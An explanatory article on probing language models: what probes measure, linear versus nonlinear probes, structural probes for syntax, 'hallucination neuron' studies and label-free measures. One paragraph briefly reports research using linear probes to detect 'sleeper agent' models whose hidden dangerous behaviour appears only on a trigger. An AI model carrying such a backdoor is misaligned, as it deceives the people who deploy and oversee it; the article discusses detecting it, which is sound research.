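# Probing language models: interpretable probes and valid measurements

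## What a probe is and what its score measures

A probe is a small model trained to predict a property of a text from the vectors (lists of numbers) that a larger language model computes while processing that text. The language model stays fixed while the probe is trained. If the probe predicts the property well on texts it wasn't trained on, researchers take this as evidence that the vectors carry information about the property. Early work looked at grammar, such as whether a noun is singular or plural. Researchers have since trained probes for the truth of statements, flaws in code and signs of hidden misbehaviour.

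Probing is a simple procedure, but interpreting a probe's success is much harder. Most of the theory of probing is an attempt to work out what that success shows about the language model.

### From a text to its vectors

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict words from their context. In the usual training, the network receives text and predicts what comes next, and an algorithm then adjusts the network's internal parameters, called weights, so that the error would be smaller on the same context (Millière, 2024, *Language Models as Models of Language*). A "pretrained" model has been trained this way on a vast body of text before anyone gives it a particular task. The text enters the network as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) splits "linguistics" into "ling", "u" and "istics".

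Each token starts with a vector from a lookup table, and the layers of the network revise that vector one after another. Nearly all current language models are transformers, and a transformer layer makes two additions to a token's vector. An attention step adds information gathered from other tokens, and a small feed-forward network then adds a term that it computes from this token's vector alone. If h is the vector going in, then, apart from a rescaling step that Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, also leave out of their notation, the layer computes

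h′ = h + Attention(h), and then h″ = h′ + MLP(h′),

where Attention(h) also depends on the vectors of the other tokens. So every layer leaves behind one vector per token. GPT-3 has 96 layers, which means that a sentence of ten tokens yields 960 vectors, each thousands of numbers long. Anyone with access to the model's internals can save all of them.

The individual numbers in these vectors are hard to interpret, and there may be no single number that is large whenever a word is plural. Single units in these networks often respond to several concepts that seem unrelated to a person, which Barez and colleagues call polysemanticity. There is even less reason to expect meaningful coordinates in the vector that passes from layer to layer. No operation in the network singles out any one axis of that space, so an engineer could in principle rotate the whole space and adjust the weights to match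 without changing the computation. A popular explanation of polysemanticity is that models pack more features into a vector than it has dimensions. This is still a hypothesis, and polysemanticity has also been found where there were enough dimensions. Either way, a model's information about plurals may lie along a direction that involves hundreds of coordinates, in which case inspecting the numbers one by one won't reveal it.

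### The procedure

A probing experiment has six steps.

1. Fix the model. The researcher picks a trained language model and freezes its weights, so that nothing in the experiment can alter it.
2. Collect vectors. The researcher runs a set of sentences through the model and saves each token's vector at some chosen layer.
3. Label them. Each vector gets the value of the property for its token, usually from a corpus that people have annotated.
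4. Train a probe. A learning algorithm adjusts the probe's own weights until its predictions fit the labels.
5. Test on new data. The probe predicts labels for vectors that it did not train on.
6. Compare with a baseline. The researcher sets the score against what a much poorer source of information would give.

Two kinds of label appear throughout the literature. A part-of-speech tag marks a word as a noun, verb, adjective and so on. A dependency tree links each word to the word it grammatically depends on. In "The dog chased a cat", "chased" is the root, "dog" and "cat" depend on it, and "the" and "a" depend on their nouns. A word's depth is the number of links between it and the root, so "chased" has depth 0 and "the" has depth 2.

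A probe is usually either linear or a multilayer perceptron (MLP). A linear probe computes Wh + b, where h is the vector and W and b are learned, and converts the result into a probability for each label. With two labels, the boundary between them is flat. An MLP adds at least one nonlinear stage. With one, it computes W₂σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂, where σ is a nonlinear function such as the one that replaces every negative number with zero. Its boundary can curve, and with enough units it can take almost any shape.

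Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, a survey of the method and its problems, points out that a probe's score, say 87.8, is neither high nor low without a comparison. One comparison is the score from always guessing the most common label. Another is a probe on simpler vectors, such as the static word embeddings of the 2010s, which give a word the same vector in every sentence. A third is a probe on a copy of the network with random weights, which can still score well. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, put probes on an untrained network for recognising handwritten digits, and the error fell from 8% to 2% as the image passed through its layers. Some researchers also estimate a ceiling, from human performance or from a separate model trained directly on the task. Belinkov writes the score as a function of the probe, the probing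 data, the probed model and that model's training data, so a change in any of these can change the score.

### Where probes came from and where they are now

Belinkov traces probing to two 2015 papers, one by Köhn and one by Gupta and colleagues, which trained classifiers on static word embeddings to predict grammatical and semantic properties. The word "probe" in this sense comes from Alain and Bengio, who worked on image classifiers and compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network to measure it without affecting it. On ResNet-50, a standard image network, the error of their probes fell almost steadily with depth, from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 after the last block, although training did not require the intermediate layers to be easy for a linear classifier to read.

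Between 2016 and 2018, several groups, including Adi, Ettinger, Conneau and their colleagues, used probes to study sentence embeddings, which compress a whole sentence into one vector. They said they did this because people were building systems on these vectors with little idea of what the vectors captured. Many probing studies followed the release of ELMo and BERT, two 2018 models that give a word a different vector in each sentence. According to Millière, these studies found that probes could recover part-of-speech tags, dependencies, semantic roles and links between pronouns and their referents from BERT.

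Probes have since been applied to other properties. *LPASS* (2025) uses linear probes to detect software vulnerabilities, and lists hallucination, document ranking and sycophancy (a model's tendency to flatter its user) among their other uses. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) trains probes for moral concepts and compares their weights, on the ground that most studies report an accuracy and discard the weights. In work on AI safety, Barez and colleagues single out a 2024 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues on "sleeper agents", models with a dangerous behaviour that stays hidden until a trigger appears. Simple linear probes could detect this behaviour even though the examples used to fit them contained neither the trigger nor the behaviour. Barez and colleagues' survey also lists judging a model's safety from probing results as an inappropriate use. A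 small example of a score helps explain why someone might accept the experiment but reject that inference.

### Four out of four

In a toy model whose vectors have only two numbers, two plural nouns have the vectors (1.2, 0.4) and (0.9, −0.7), and two singular nouns have (−1.1, 0.5) and (−0.8, −0.2). A linear probe with weights (2, 0) and no added constant doubles the first number, so its outputs are 2.4, 1.8, −2.2 and −1.6. If positive outputs count as "plural" and negative ones as "singular", the probe's accuracy, the share of items it labels correctly, is 100%.

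Accuracy treats a confident answer and a hesitant one alike, so researchers often use a finer measure. It starts from entropy, the uncertainty about the label before anyone looks at a vector:

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y).

The entropy of the labels is 1 bit when singular and plural nouns are equally common. If nine nouns in ten were singular, it would be about 0.47 bits, and a probe that always outputs "singular" would reach 90% accuracy without using any information about the noun. Cross-entropy measures how uncertain we are about the label given the probe's output. It is the average of −log₂ q, where q is the probability the probe assigns to the correct label. In this example, the standard conversion, 1/(1 + e^−s) for an output s, gives the correct labels probabilities of about 0.92, 0.86, 0.90 and 0.83. The cross-entropy is therefore 0.19 bits, compared with 1 bit for blind guessing. A probe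 with weights (4, 0) has the same accuracy but a cross-entropy of 0.03 bits.

The perfect score could mean that the model represents grammatical number, and that its training has arranged the first coordinate so that plurals fall on one side and singulars on the other. The researcher would like to report this interpretation.

The probe may also have learned the task by itself. A straight line can reproduce 14 of the 16 possible ways of labelling these four points, so if the researcher fitted the weights on these nouns, a perfect score was nearly guaranteed. Testing on new nouns helps, but with only four, coin tosses would get them all right one time in sixteen. With real vectors, which are thousands of numbers long, the problem can remain even with separate test sentences, because the same words appear in training and test sentences and a flexible probe can memorise that "dogs" is plural.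 To detect this, Hewitt and Liang proposed selectivity, which is a probe's accuracy minus its accuracy on randomly assigned labels.

A third possibility is that the probe detects a correlate of the property. Most English plurals end in "s", so the first coordinate might track the final letter rather than number. Testing on words like "mice" and "lens" would distinguish the two, but only if the data include such words. Barez and colleagues give the example of word frequency, which correlates with part of speech.

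Finally, the information may be there and idle. The model has to choose between "is" and "are" after a noun, and it could make that choice from something else entirely, with the first coordinate a leftover from earlier processing. Belinkov regards this as a main limitation of the whole approach. Once the experimenter has saved the vectors, the model's own predictions drop out of the experiment, so the score cannot depend on them. (Ablation studies, in which researchers delete a property from the vectors and see whether the output suffers, have come out both ways.)

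Low scores are ambiguous too. The vectors may lack the property, the probe may be too weak to extract it, or there may be too little data to detect an effect. Su and Zhang (2026), in *Encoding, Decodability, and Use*, had too little data when they tried to predict a drone's approach speed from a video classifier's representations. Their best correlation was 0.080, but their test could reliably detect only correlations of at least 0.599, so the result is not evidence that the information is missing.

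### Present, decodable, used

Early probing papers took good scores to show the "quality" of a representation, or the "readability" or "extractability" of a property, and Belinkov complains that these terms were often left undefined. Three notions cover most of what people meant by them. The definitions below follow Su and Zhang, who write "encoded" where this text uses "present". Let Y be the property and h the representation.

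Regardless of any probe, Y is *present* in h if knowing h reduces the uncertainty about Y, that is, if the mutual information I(Y; h) = H(Y) − H(Y | h) is above zero.

Y is *decodable* from h, relative to a family of probes and a tolerance ε, if some probe g in the family has an expected loss E[ℓ(g(h), Y)] below ε. The loss ℓ can be any chosen loss function, such as cross-entropy or squared error. Y may be decodable relative to one family but not another.

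The model *uses* Y if P(output | do(Y = y₁)) differs from P(output | do(Y = y₂)) for some pair of values y₁ and y₂. Here, do(Y = y₁) means setting Y to y₁ and leaving everything else alone, rather than collecting texts in which Y happened to equal y₁. In a language model, the experimenter changes Y inside the network.

A small example shows that a property can be present in a vector and decodable by MLPs but not by linear probes. Let h = (a, b, c), where three independent coin tosses make each entry +1 or −1, and let the model output "yes" exactly when c is +1. Let the first property be whether a and b agree. The vector determines the answer, so the full bit of information is present. A linear probe's best cross-entropy is still 1 bit, which it gets by ignoring the vector and giving each answer a probability of one half. (It could get three of the four combinations of a and b right if scored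 by accuracy, so the result depends on the loss as well as the probe family.) An MLP with two hidden units solves the problem exactly, since the absolute value of a + b is 2 when they agree and 0 when they don't.

A linear probe with weights (2, 0, 0) reads the sign of a without error, so the sign is decodable. However, the model doesn't use it. The output depends only on c, so flipping a inside the model leaves the output unchanged.

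A model can also use a property that linear probes cannot read. This would happen if we rewired the model to output "yes" when a and b agree. A linear probe's failure to find a property is therefore poor evidence that the model ignores it.

Su and Zhang also prove a stronger version of the first gap. Their representation keeps only the square of a normally distributed number with mean zero. The square determines the number's size but not its sign, so it carries some information about the number. Even so, no readout can predict the number with lower average squared error than always guessing zero.

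The presence of information alone is a weak condition, since the raw text already contains whatever the network could extract from it. Alain and Bengio illustrate this by comparing a photograph of a lion with a long printout of the file's bytes. The printout contains more information, but only the picture lets a person see the lion in time to run. Processing can never add information about the input, yet their probes did better at deeper layers, and they concluded that networks put information into a more convenient form. Decodability is therefore more interesting than presence, which is also why the choice of probe family matters.

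### Two aims that pull apart

Researchers want a probe to be interpretable and its score to be a valid measurement. If a probe is interpretable, a person should be able to tell from its form which feature of the vectors produces the score. For example, the weights (2, 0) show that only the first coordinate affects the score. The score is a valid measurement if it varies with the thing it is said to measure and with nothing else.

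There would be little conflict between making a probe interpretable and making its score valid if researchers already understood the probed model. They would know in what form the model stores grammatical number, for example, and could choose a probe of that form and check it. With an opaque model, they have to guess the form. A simple probe has weights that people can read, but a low score may mean only that the guess was wrong. A large MLP covers many more forms, but it is a second network that nobody can read, and its score may depend a good deal on what it learned in its own training. Li, Yin and Lin (2023) state in *Rethinking the Construction of Effective Metrics* that it is hard to have both an interpretable "white-box" model and a rigorous metric when the source model is not itself interpretable.

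"White-box" has two meanings. Li and colleagues use it for a probe whose workings can be inspected, while the auditing literature uses it for a person's access to the model under study. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) reserves the term for full access, including weights, activations (the vectors discussed here), gradients and the ability to fine-tune, and classes access to some activations as "grey-box". An auditor can therefore run a white-box probe with only grey-box access, or choose an MLP, which is itself a black box, despite having full white-box access. From here on, "white-box" describes the probe.

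Two examples illustrate the tradeoff between interpretability and validity. The cosine of the angle between two word vectors is a very transparent measure, and it has no trained parts that could learn the task. But it tends to underestimate how similar frequent words are, so it reflects frequency as well as similarity. Hewitt and Manning's structural probe (2019) is more valid but harder to interpret. It applies a learned linear map to each word's vector and uses the squared length of the result to predict the word's depth in the dependency tree. The score is grounded in syntax through annotated trees, and BERT's vectors do better on it than static embeddings, as expected. But, as Li and colleagues object, nobody can work back from the score to the geometry that produced it, or say what arrangement of vectors would count as good.

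Researchers commonly validate a syntax probe by checking that it gives better scores to vectors already known to be better, such as BERT's over static ones. Passing this check shows that the probe can distinguish two sources of vectors. It could do so using any difference between them, and BERT's vectors differ from static embeddings in many ways besides syntax.

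## What makes a probe interpretable

Researchers call a probe interpretable for three reasons. It may have few parameters, which limits its ability to learn a task by itself. It may have weights that a person can read, as in the toy model, where the weights (2, 0) showed that only the first coordinate mattered. Or its output may have a known geometric meaning, such as a distance, so that a good fit shows what shape the vectors form.

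A probe can be interpretable in one of these ways and not in the others. A linear probe for grammatical number in Llama-3.1-8B, whose vectors have 4,096 entries, has 4,097 parameters. That is very small for a neural network, but few people would learn anything from reading the weights, which may not mean much individually. Hewitt and Manning's structural probe can have over a million parameters and still test a precise claim about geometry.

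### Weights that could have been different

If two coordinates of a vector are always equal, the probe weights (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1) give the same output for every word, and more data of this kind won't help choose between them. The weights (2, 0) therefore don't show that only the first coordinate matters, since the model may go on to use only the second.

Training algorithms usually break such ties with a penalty on the size of the weights. An L2 penalty adds up the squares of the weights, which gives 4, 4 and 2, so it favours (1, 1). An L1 penalty adds up their absolute values, which gives 2 in all three cases. If the coordinates are nearly equal, noise in the sample can determine which of them an L1-penalised probe keeps. Researchers like the L1 penalty because it sets most weights to exactly zero, leaving a short list of coordinates that looks like an explanation.

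Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) tested one such list in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*. Gao and colleagues had reported in 2025 that a small set of neurons can be used to detect and influence a language model's false answers. A neuron here is one entry of the MLP's hidden stage, σ(W₁h + b₁). Cavus and colleagues repeated the search in Gemma 3 4B and its medical version, MedGemma 4B, which each have 34 layers of 10,240 neurons, or 348,160 in total. The models answered each question from three collections ten times, and the researchers kept only the questions that a model got right every time or never. They then computed how much each neuron contributed to its layer's output, trained an L1-penalised linear probe to separate true answers from false ones, and called the neurons with nonzero weights "hallucination neurons".

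The table gives the results for Gemma 3 4B. AUROC is the probability that the probe ranks a random false answer above a random true one, so 0.5 is chance. To measure stability, the researchers refitted the probe on five resamples of the data and averaged the overlap between the sets of neurons it selected. The overlap between two sets is the number of neurons they share divided by the number that appear in either.

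| Questions | Neurons selected | AUROC | Neurons with a close substitute (correlation above 0.7) | Stability | Also top-ranked under an L2 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general trivia) | 10 | 0.820 | 7 | 0.47 | 1 |
| BioASQ (biomedical) | 8 | 0.974 | 8 | 0.69 | 2 |
| NQ-Open (web questions) | 4 | 0.628 | 4 | 0.45 | 0 |

Eight neurons out of 348,160 can detect false biomedical answers very well. But 19 of the 22 selected neurons had a close substitute among the neurons that the probe left out. With an overlap of 0.47, two sets of ten neurons share only about six, so a different sample of questions would have produced a noticeably different list. We would expect the poor agreement with the L2 penalty from the example of the two equal coordinates.

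The probes also worked on datasets they were not trained on. A probe trained on TriviaQA reached an AUROC of 0.868 on BioASQ, although separate searches on the two datasets selected only four of the same neurons. The searches on BioASQ and NQ-Open selected none of the same neurons, yet each probe still beat chance on the other dataset. The signal therefore seems to be spread over a large group of correlated neurons, from which each search selects a few. Cavus and colleagues conclude that detecting a behaviour and locating it are separate claims, and their evidence supports only the claim of detection. Their cutoffs are rules of thumb, and both models they tested belong to the same family.

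Their claim to have exceeded the original detection results is weaker, because they compare gaps in AUROC with the original paper's gaps in accuracy, a different measure. Their evidence that the neurons influence answers is also weak. Setting the TriviaQA neurons to zero lowered accuracy from 49.6% to 47.2%, but zeroing random neurons from the same layers lowered it to 48.2%. The significance test compared the altered model with the unaltered one rather than with the random control. Doubling the neurons' activity lowered accuracy as well. These drops could also come from a general disturbance of the model, which the researchers say they cannot rule out.

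### Choosing inputs that already mean something

Giving the probe better inputs can also make its weights readable. In *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT*, Coenen, Reif and colleagues (2019) gave a linear probe one number from each of BERT's attention heads (the parallel units of an attention step), measuring how strongly that head connects one word to another. The probe judged whether a grammatical dependency links the two words, with 85.8% accuracy on balanced data, and a second probe chose among 30 dependency types with 71.9% accuracy. Each weight belongs to a known head, so a large weight at least points to a specific part of the network, although correlated heads would cause the same trouble as correlated neurons.

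Sparse autoencoders apply this idea to the vectors themselves. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a vector h as a much longer vector z with few nonzero entries, from which it can approximately rebuild h. Researchers hope that each entry of z responds to a single concept, whereas a neuron often responds to several. They have found an entry for words beginning with "w" in a small model and one for the Golden Gate Bridge in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Increasing the bridge entry pushes the model's output towards the bridge. If a probe had nonzero weights on only three such entries, a reader could understand it from the three concepts and their weights.

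In 2025, Kantamneni and colleagues compared probes on autoencoder entries with plain probes on the original vectors. They tested settings where ready-made concepts ought to help, including scarce data, unbalanced classes, wrong labels and test data that differ from the training data. The autoencoders gave no consistent advantage over good ordinary baselines. Someone might still prefer them because they are easier to read, but their readability depends on the descriptions of the entries, which are guesses from examples. An autoencoder can also split one concept across several entries, and an L1-penalised probe may again choose among them arbitrarily.

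### The argument for linear probes

Linear probes and sparse autoencoders both treat concepts as directions in the space of vectors. The usual argument for linear probes is based on the probed model's architecture and has four premises.

1. Apart from rescaling, the model begins every later operation on h by multiplying it by a matrix. Attention compares Kh for one word with Qh for another, where K and Q are learned matrices. The feed-forward network computes W₁h, and the output layer scores each possible next word by the dot product of h with a vector for that word.
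2. Each row of such a matrix takes a weighted sum of the entries of h, as a linear probe does. So if a probe with weights w can detect plurals, a neuron in the next layer could have the same weights and detect them in one step.
3. A property that is not linearly decodable takes more work. In the coin-toss example, it took two hidden units to tell whether a and b agreed.
4. Training favours arrangements that make information cheap to retrieve.

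The conclusion is that a linear probe finds what the model can easily access. The first two premises are facts about transformers, and they are enough to show that the next layer can easily access a linearly decodable property. They don't show that any neuron has weights like the probe's. Some people also want to infer that the model doesn't use a property that linear probes miss, which requires a strong form of the fourth premise. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes the idea that networks prefer retrieval that takes little computation as "largely speculative". The rewired coin-toss model also showed that a network can use what linear probes miss.

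Mathematical results show that the standard output layer and the usual training loss promote linear structure. However, the proofs cover only the final layer, and experiments tend to find the clearest linear structure in the middle of the network. Lee and colleagues list this mismatch as an open problem. Alain and Bengio had also explained the rising linear separability in their image classifiers as an indirect effect of the constraint on the last layer, but their probes predicted the same labels as the network itself. Nothing forces a language model's last layer to separate nouns from verbs, because it only has to separate possible next words.

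The most common objection to linear probes is that they may miss structure that a model doesn't store in linear form. White, Pimentel and colleagues (2021), in *A Non-Linear Structural Probe*, see no prior reason to expect BERT to store its knowledge in a form suited to linear models, and they cite Saphra and Lopez for the worry that simple probes miss structure. In *Understanding Learning Dynamics Of Language Models with SVCCA* (2018), Saphra and Lopez compared a language model's vectors directly at different times in training. They found substantial changes that affected how well the model predicted words, but the scores of a classifier for word tags stayed about the same. They concluded that such classifiers are no use for studying how a model learns. Their classifier had a nonlinear stage, so this objection isn't limited to linear probes.

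### Features that are not directions

The "linear representation hypothesis" is the claim that networks represent features as directions. Lee and colleagues counted two new papers using the phrase in 2022 and 447 in 2025. The strong form of the hypothesis covers every feature a network uses, and there are good counterexamples to it. GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in a circle, several larger models place numbers on a spiral, and some recurrent networks store a token's position in concentric shells. The weak form covers only some features. Many examples support it, but it's almost impossible to refute, because its defenders can always reply that a counterexample wasn't one of the features they meant.

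A linear probe can perfectly decode values from a nonlinear arrangement. If the seven days of the week lie at equal angles on a circle, a linear probe can score each day by the dot product of h with that day's position. The correct day always gets the highest score, so the probe reaches 100% accuracy. It would also reach 100% if the days lay along seven unrelated directions, so finding the circle requires examining the geometry.

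A linear probe's success also depends on how the researcher defines the property. Nanda and colleagues (2023) probed a small transformer trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a white or a black piece were only 62–75% accurate. When the labels were "mine" and "yours", relative to the player to move, accuracy rose to 99% at the fourth of seven layers. A piece's colour depends on both whether it is "mine" and whose turn it is, so working it out is like telling whether two coin tosses agree. The model represented this information linearly, but as "mine" and "yours" rather than as the colours that the researchers tried first.

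Lee and colleagues therefore propose that any claim of linearity should specify the model, layer, feature and data, and should say whether a linear form is merely present or the model uses it. Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026) report results that support this caution. In *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, they trained linear probes to predict how a model would answer a question about a sentence, such as whether its tense is past, present or future, from a vector that the model computed without seeing the question. For tense, the gap between the predicted and actual probabilities (Kullback–Leibler divergence) was about 0.02 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.23 for Gemma-2-2B. Surface features were most linear in early layers and abstract ones in middle layers, and rewording the question changed the results.

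Valer and colleagues trained their probes on Llama's own answers about whether a statement was subjective. Llama was often wrong, and the probes could approximately recover its wrong answers from the middle layers. A good fit in this experiment therefore doesn't show whether Llama's answers are correct.

### Trees as distances

A linear classifier tests only whether a flat boundary separates the labels. In *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, Hewitt and Manning (2019) tested the stronger claim that the geometry of a sentence's word vectors represents its whole dependency tree. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, Hewitt's informal account of the work, presents the choice of a probe family as a hypothesis about how a model encodes something. For the structural probe, that hypothesis is about the distances between word vectors.

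The distance between two words in a tree is the number of links on the path between them. In "The chef who went to the store was out of food", "chef" is one link away from "was", while "store", which stands right next to "was", is four links away. The full set of distances determines the tree, apart from the direction of the links, because the words at distance 1 are neighbours. The probe is a matrix B, the same for all sentences, chosen so that for every pair of words i and j

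‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² ≈ tree distance between i and j.

Training adds up the absolute differences between the two sides over all pairs in a sentence, divides by the square of the sentence's length, and adjusts B to make the total small. To recover a tree from the predicted distances, the researcher joins the words into the tree whose links have the smallest total length. A second probe with its own matrix predicts depth:

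‖Bhᵢ‖² ≈ depth of word i.

The deeper of two linked words is the dependent one, so depth supplies the missing directions.

A three-word chain shows how squared distance can equal tree distance, even though plain distance seems the more natural match. In "Old dogs barked", "barked" is the root, "dogs" depends on it and "old" depends on "dogs". If "barked" is at (0, 0), "dogs" at (1, 0) and "old" at (1, 1), each dependency is a step of length 1, and the two steps are at right angles. By Pythagoras, the squared distance from "barked" to "old" is 1 + 1 = 2, which is the tree distance, while the plain distance is about 1.41. The words' squared distances from the origin are 0, 1 and 2, which are their depths in the tree.

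Plain distances can also fit a chain, because the three words can sit on a straight line at 0, 1 and 2, but they can't fit a tree that branches. In "She sent him flowers", the other three words all depend on "sent", so each is at tree distance 1 from "sent" and 2 from the other two. With plain distances, "she" and "him" would have to lie on opposite sides of "sent". "Flowers" would also have to lie opposite "she", which would put it in the same place as "him", although their tree distance is 2. Squared distances fit if the three words lie one unit from "sent" in perpendicular directions, because the squared distance between any two of them is then 2.

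Coenen and colleagues proved that this construction works for every tree. A tree of n words needs n − 1 dimensions, one for each link, and the squared distance between two words equals the number of links between them. A network could use random directions, since these are nearly perpendicular in a space of many dimensions.

Hewitt and Manning trained the probe on English newspaper text and compared ELMo and BERT with several baselines:

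| Source of the distances and depths | Links recovered | Roots identified |
|---|---|---|
| Each word linked to the next, without vectors | 48.9% | 2.9% |
| ELMo's input layer, without context | 26.8% | 54.3% |
| The same, passed through an untrained recurrent layer | 59.8% | 64.4% |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0% | 86.5% |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5% | 89.4% |
| BERT-large, layer 16 | 81.7% | 90.1% |

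The untrained layer has the same capacity as ELMo's and also mixes in context, but it scores 17 points lower. So the probe does not simply learn to parse from any vectors that contain the words and their context. Hewitt and Manning acknowledge that a deep network trained on the same vectors would almost certainly recover more links, but parsing accuracy was secondary to testing one strict hypothesis about geometry.

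### What the matrix B tells us

BERT-large's vectors have 1,024 entries, so if the structural probe's matrix B is square, it has 1,048,576 parameters. Nobody can read them, and they aren't unique either, because the predictions depend only on the product BᵀB. Rotating the space after applying B may change every entry of the matrix, but it leaves all the distances the same. The structural probe therefore fails the tests of few parameters and readable weights, but it offers a picture of the tree as a set of perpendicular steps.

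When Hewitt and Manning limited the number of rows in B, they found no further gains beyond 64 or 128 rows. This suggests that a small part of the vector is enough to encode the tree. *Finding Universal Grammatical Relations in Multilingual BERT* (2020) calls the space spanned by the rows of B the "syntactic subspace". An exact layout of the tree for a 50-word sentence needs 49 dimensions, so this subspace may not be much larger than necessary.

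The proof by Coenen and colleagues partly answers Li and colleagues' objection to the structural probe, because it shows how the vectors should ideally be arranged after B transforms them. Every link should have a squared length of 1, but in BERT the averages vary regularly with the grammatical relation, from about 1.2 to 2.5. The proof doesn't determine how the original vectors should be arranged, and infinitely many arrangements could give the same result after the transformation.

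Which probe does better also depends on the score. *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* (2020) compared the structural probe with a conventional parser that has the same parameters. The parser recovered more links in seven of nine languages, with a lead of 11.1 percentage points in English, but the structural probe's distances correlated better with the true distances. Someone who only wants the links has little reason to prefer the structural probe.

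### Curved distances and other models

White and colleagues replaced the structural probe's distance with a curved one that has the same number of parameters:

d² = 2 − 2 exp(−‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² / 2σ²),

where σ sets the scale. They tested it on a multilingual BERT in six languages, and it recovered more links than the linear probe in all of them. The score rose from 57.96% to 62.77% in English and from 48.52% to 56.96% in Tamil. White and colleagues took this to suggest that BERT encodes at least part of its syntax nonlinearly. They also pointed out that the formula resembles the one for attention, provided that the transformed vectors all have length 1.

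The curved probe's improvement doesn't show that the encoding is nonlinear. For a fixed matrix B, the curved distance grows whenever the ordinary distance grows, so both distances put all pairs of words in the same order. The recovered tree depends only on that order, so a linear probe with the same B would recover the same tree. The improvement must come from training, which arrived at a different B. White and colleagues suggest how this could happen. The curved d² can't exceed 2, so training depends mostly on close pairs, which matter most for the links. The correlation with the true distances got worse in English, Finnish and Korean, as one would expect if distant pairs had little effect on training.

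This also shows that parameter count is a poor measure of a probe's interpretability. The two probes have the same number of parameters, but distances in the curved one no longer correspond to the number of links between words, because the words at the far ends of a long sentence all end up roughly the same distance apart.

Hyperbolic probes use hyperbolic space instead of squared distances. The volume of hyperbolic space grows exponentially with distance from a centre, much as the number of nodes in a branching tree can grow with depth, so trees fit into a few dimensions. Chen and colleagues built such a probe for BERT in 2021. Coenen and colleagues thought perpendicular steps might make hyperbolic geometry unnecessary, because such steps are simple and a random construction approximates them. Saving a few dimensions is not a strong reason to switch to hyperbolic space when hundreds are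 available.

All these scores come from models that use the words on both sides of each word, whereas most current chat models process text from left to right. Such a model computes its vector for "Old" in "Old dogs barked" before it reaches the root, "barked", so the vector can reflect the word's depth only to the extent that the beginning of the sentence predicts it. A lower structural score for a left-to-right model might reflect the order in which it receives words rather than a poorer representation of syntax, so the BERT and ELMo scores are not a suitable standard for judging these models.

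### Measures without labels

Some researchers avoid trained probes altogether and compare vectors directly, usually with the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = u · v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖).

The cosine formula assumes that the origin is a meaningful point and that all coordinates deserve the same weight. In the toy model, the plural nouns (1.2, 0.4) and (0.9, −0.7) have a cosine of 0.55, while the first of them and the singular noun (−1.1, 0.5) have a cosine of −0.73. If we add 5 to every coordinate, the two cosines become 0.996 and 0.972. The differences between the words and the structural probe's distances stay the same, but all the nouns are now nearly identical by cosine.

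The vectors in real models often crowd into a narrow cone, a property called anisotropy, so even unrelated words have a high cosine. A word's self-similarity is the average cosine between its vectors in different sentences. To correct this measure for anisotropy, Ethayarajh (2019) proposed subtracting the average cosine between the vectors of random words. If a word has a self-similarity of 0.95 and random words have an average cosine of 0.90, the adjusted value is 0.05. Researchers read a low adjusted value as a sign that the model adapts the word's vector strongly to its context.

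The correction subtracts the same number from every cosine, so it can't restore differences that the cone has shrunk. In the shifted toy example, the gap between the two cosines shrank from 1.29 to 0.02, and it is still 0.02 after the correction. Adjusted values from a very narrow cone and a wide one are therefore on different scales, which is a problem when comparing layers or models.

Self-similarity also assumes that changes in a word's vector reflect changes in its meaning. Coenen and colleagues tested something close to this by using "and" to join two sentences that contain the same word in different senses, such as "went to London" and "went prone on his stomach". Joining the sentences doesn't change the word's meaning in either half, but its vector moved towards the other sense, and the share of words whose final-layer vector was closer to the wrong sense rose from 2.43% to 8.23%.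 Self-similarity would count that drift as sensitivity to context. A measure without labels still depends on an assumption about what good vectors look like, and Li and colleagues' tree topological probe makes that assumption explicit as a geometric constraint.

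## Replacing labels with geometric constraints

Li and colleagues place the structural probe and self-similarity at opposite ends of a trade-off between practical meaning and ease of mathematical analysis. Human labels give the structural probe's error a practical meaning, but the error is hard to analyse mathematically because nobody has a formula for the trees that linguists draw. Self-similarity measures the vectors' own geometry, so a mathematician can study how it depends on their rank (the number of independent directions they span), but showing that it tracks anything in linguistics would require labels.

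Labels also reflect conventions. Linguists disagree about whether "to" or "store" is the head of "to the store", and Hewitt and Manning count avoiding such decisions as one advantage of probing distances. Li and colleagues imagine a planet whose language is English with the letters swapped around. A model would learn that language exactly as BERT learns English, so the choice of letters can't explain how either model works. They regard slang and grammatical exceptions as similar historical accidents and want a metric that excludes such accidents.

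The tree topological probe has the same form as the structural probe but does not use annotated trees. It compares the predicted depths of a sentence's words with the closest set of depths that a tree could have.

### Depths that a tree can have

As in the structural probe, the predicted depth of word i is pᵢ = ‖Bhᵢ‖². Li and colleagues count the root as depth 1 rather than 0, so "The dog chased a cat" has the depths 3, 2, 1, 3, 2. The depths in any tree meet two conditions:

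- Boundary condition: exactly one word has depth 1, and no word has a smaller depth. If the sentence has two or more words, at least one has depth 2.
- Recursion condition: when we sort the depths from smallest to largest, each one either equals the one before it or exceeds it by 1.

The sequence 1, 1, 2 breaks the boundary condition because it has two roots. The sequence 1, 2, 4 breaks the recursion condition because the word at depth 4 has no word at depth 3 to depend on. Every sequence that meets both conditions belongs to some tree, since we can link each word at depth d to any word at depth d − 1. A five-word sentence has 375 valid sequences, and one of them matches the annotated tree.

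To meet the conditions, the matrix B should map the word vectors of each sentence onto concentric spheres with squared radii 1, 2, 3 and so on. One word should be on the innermost sphere, and every sphere between it and the outermost occupied one should hold at least one word. If the root were at depth 0 instead, the innermost sphere would shrink to a point, and Li and colleagues worry that the probe might then treat the root differently from other words.

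However, depths don't determine which words depend on which. The depths 1, 2, 2, 3 fit two trees, because the last word could depend on either word at depth 2. So despite its name, the tree topological probe doesn't test these dependencies.

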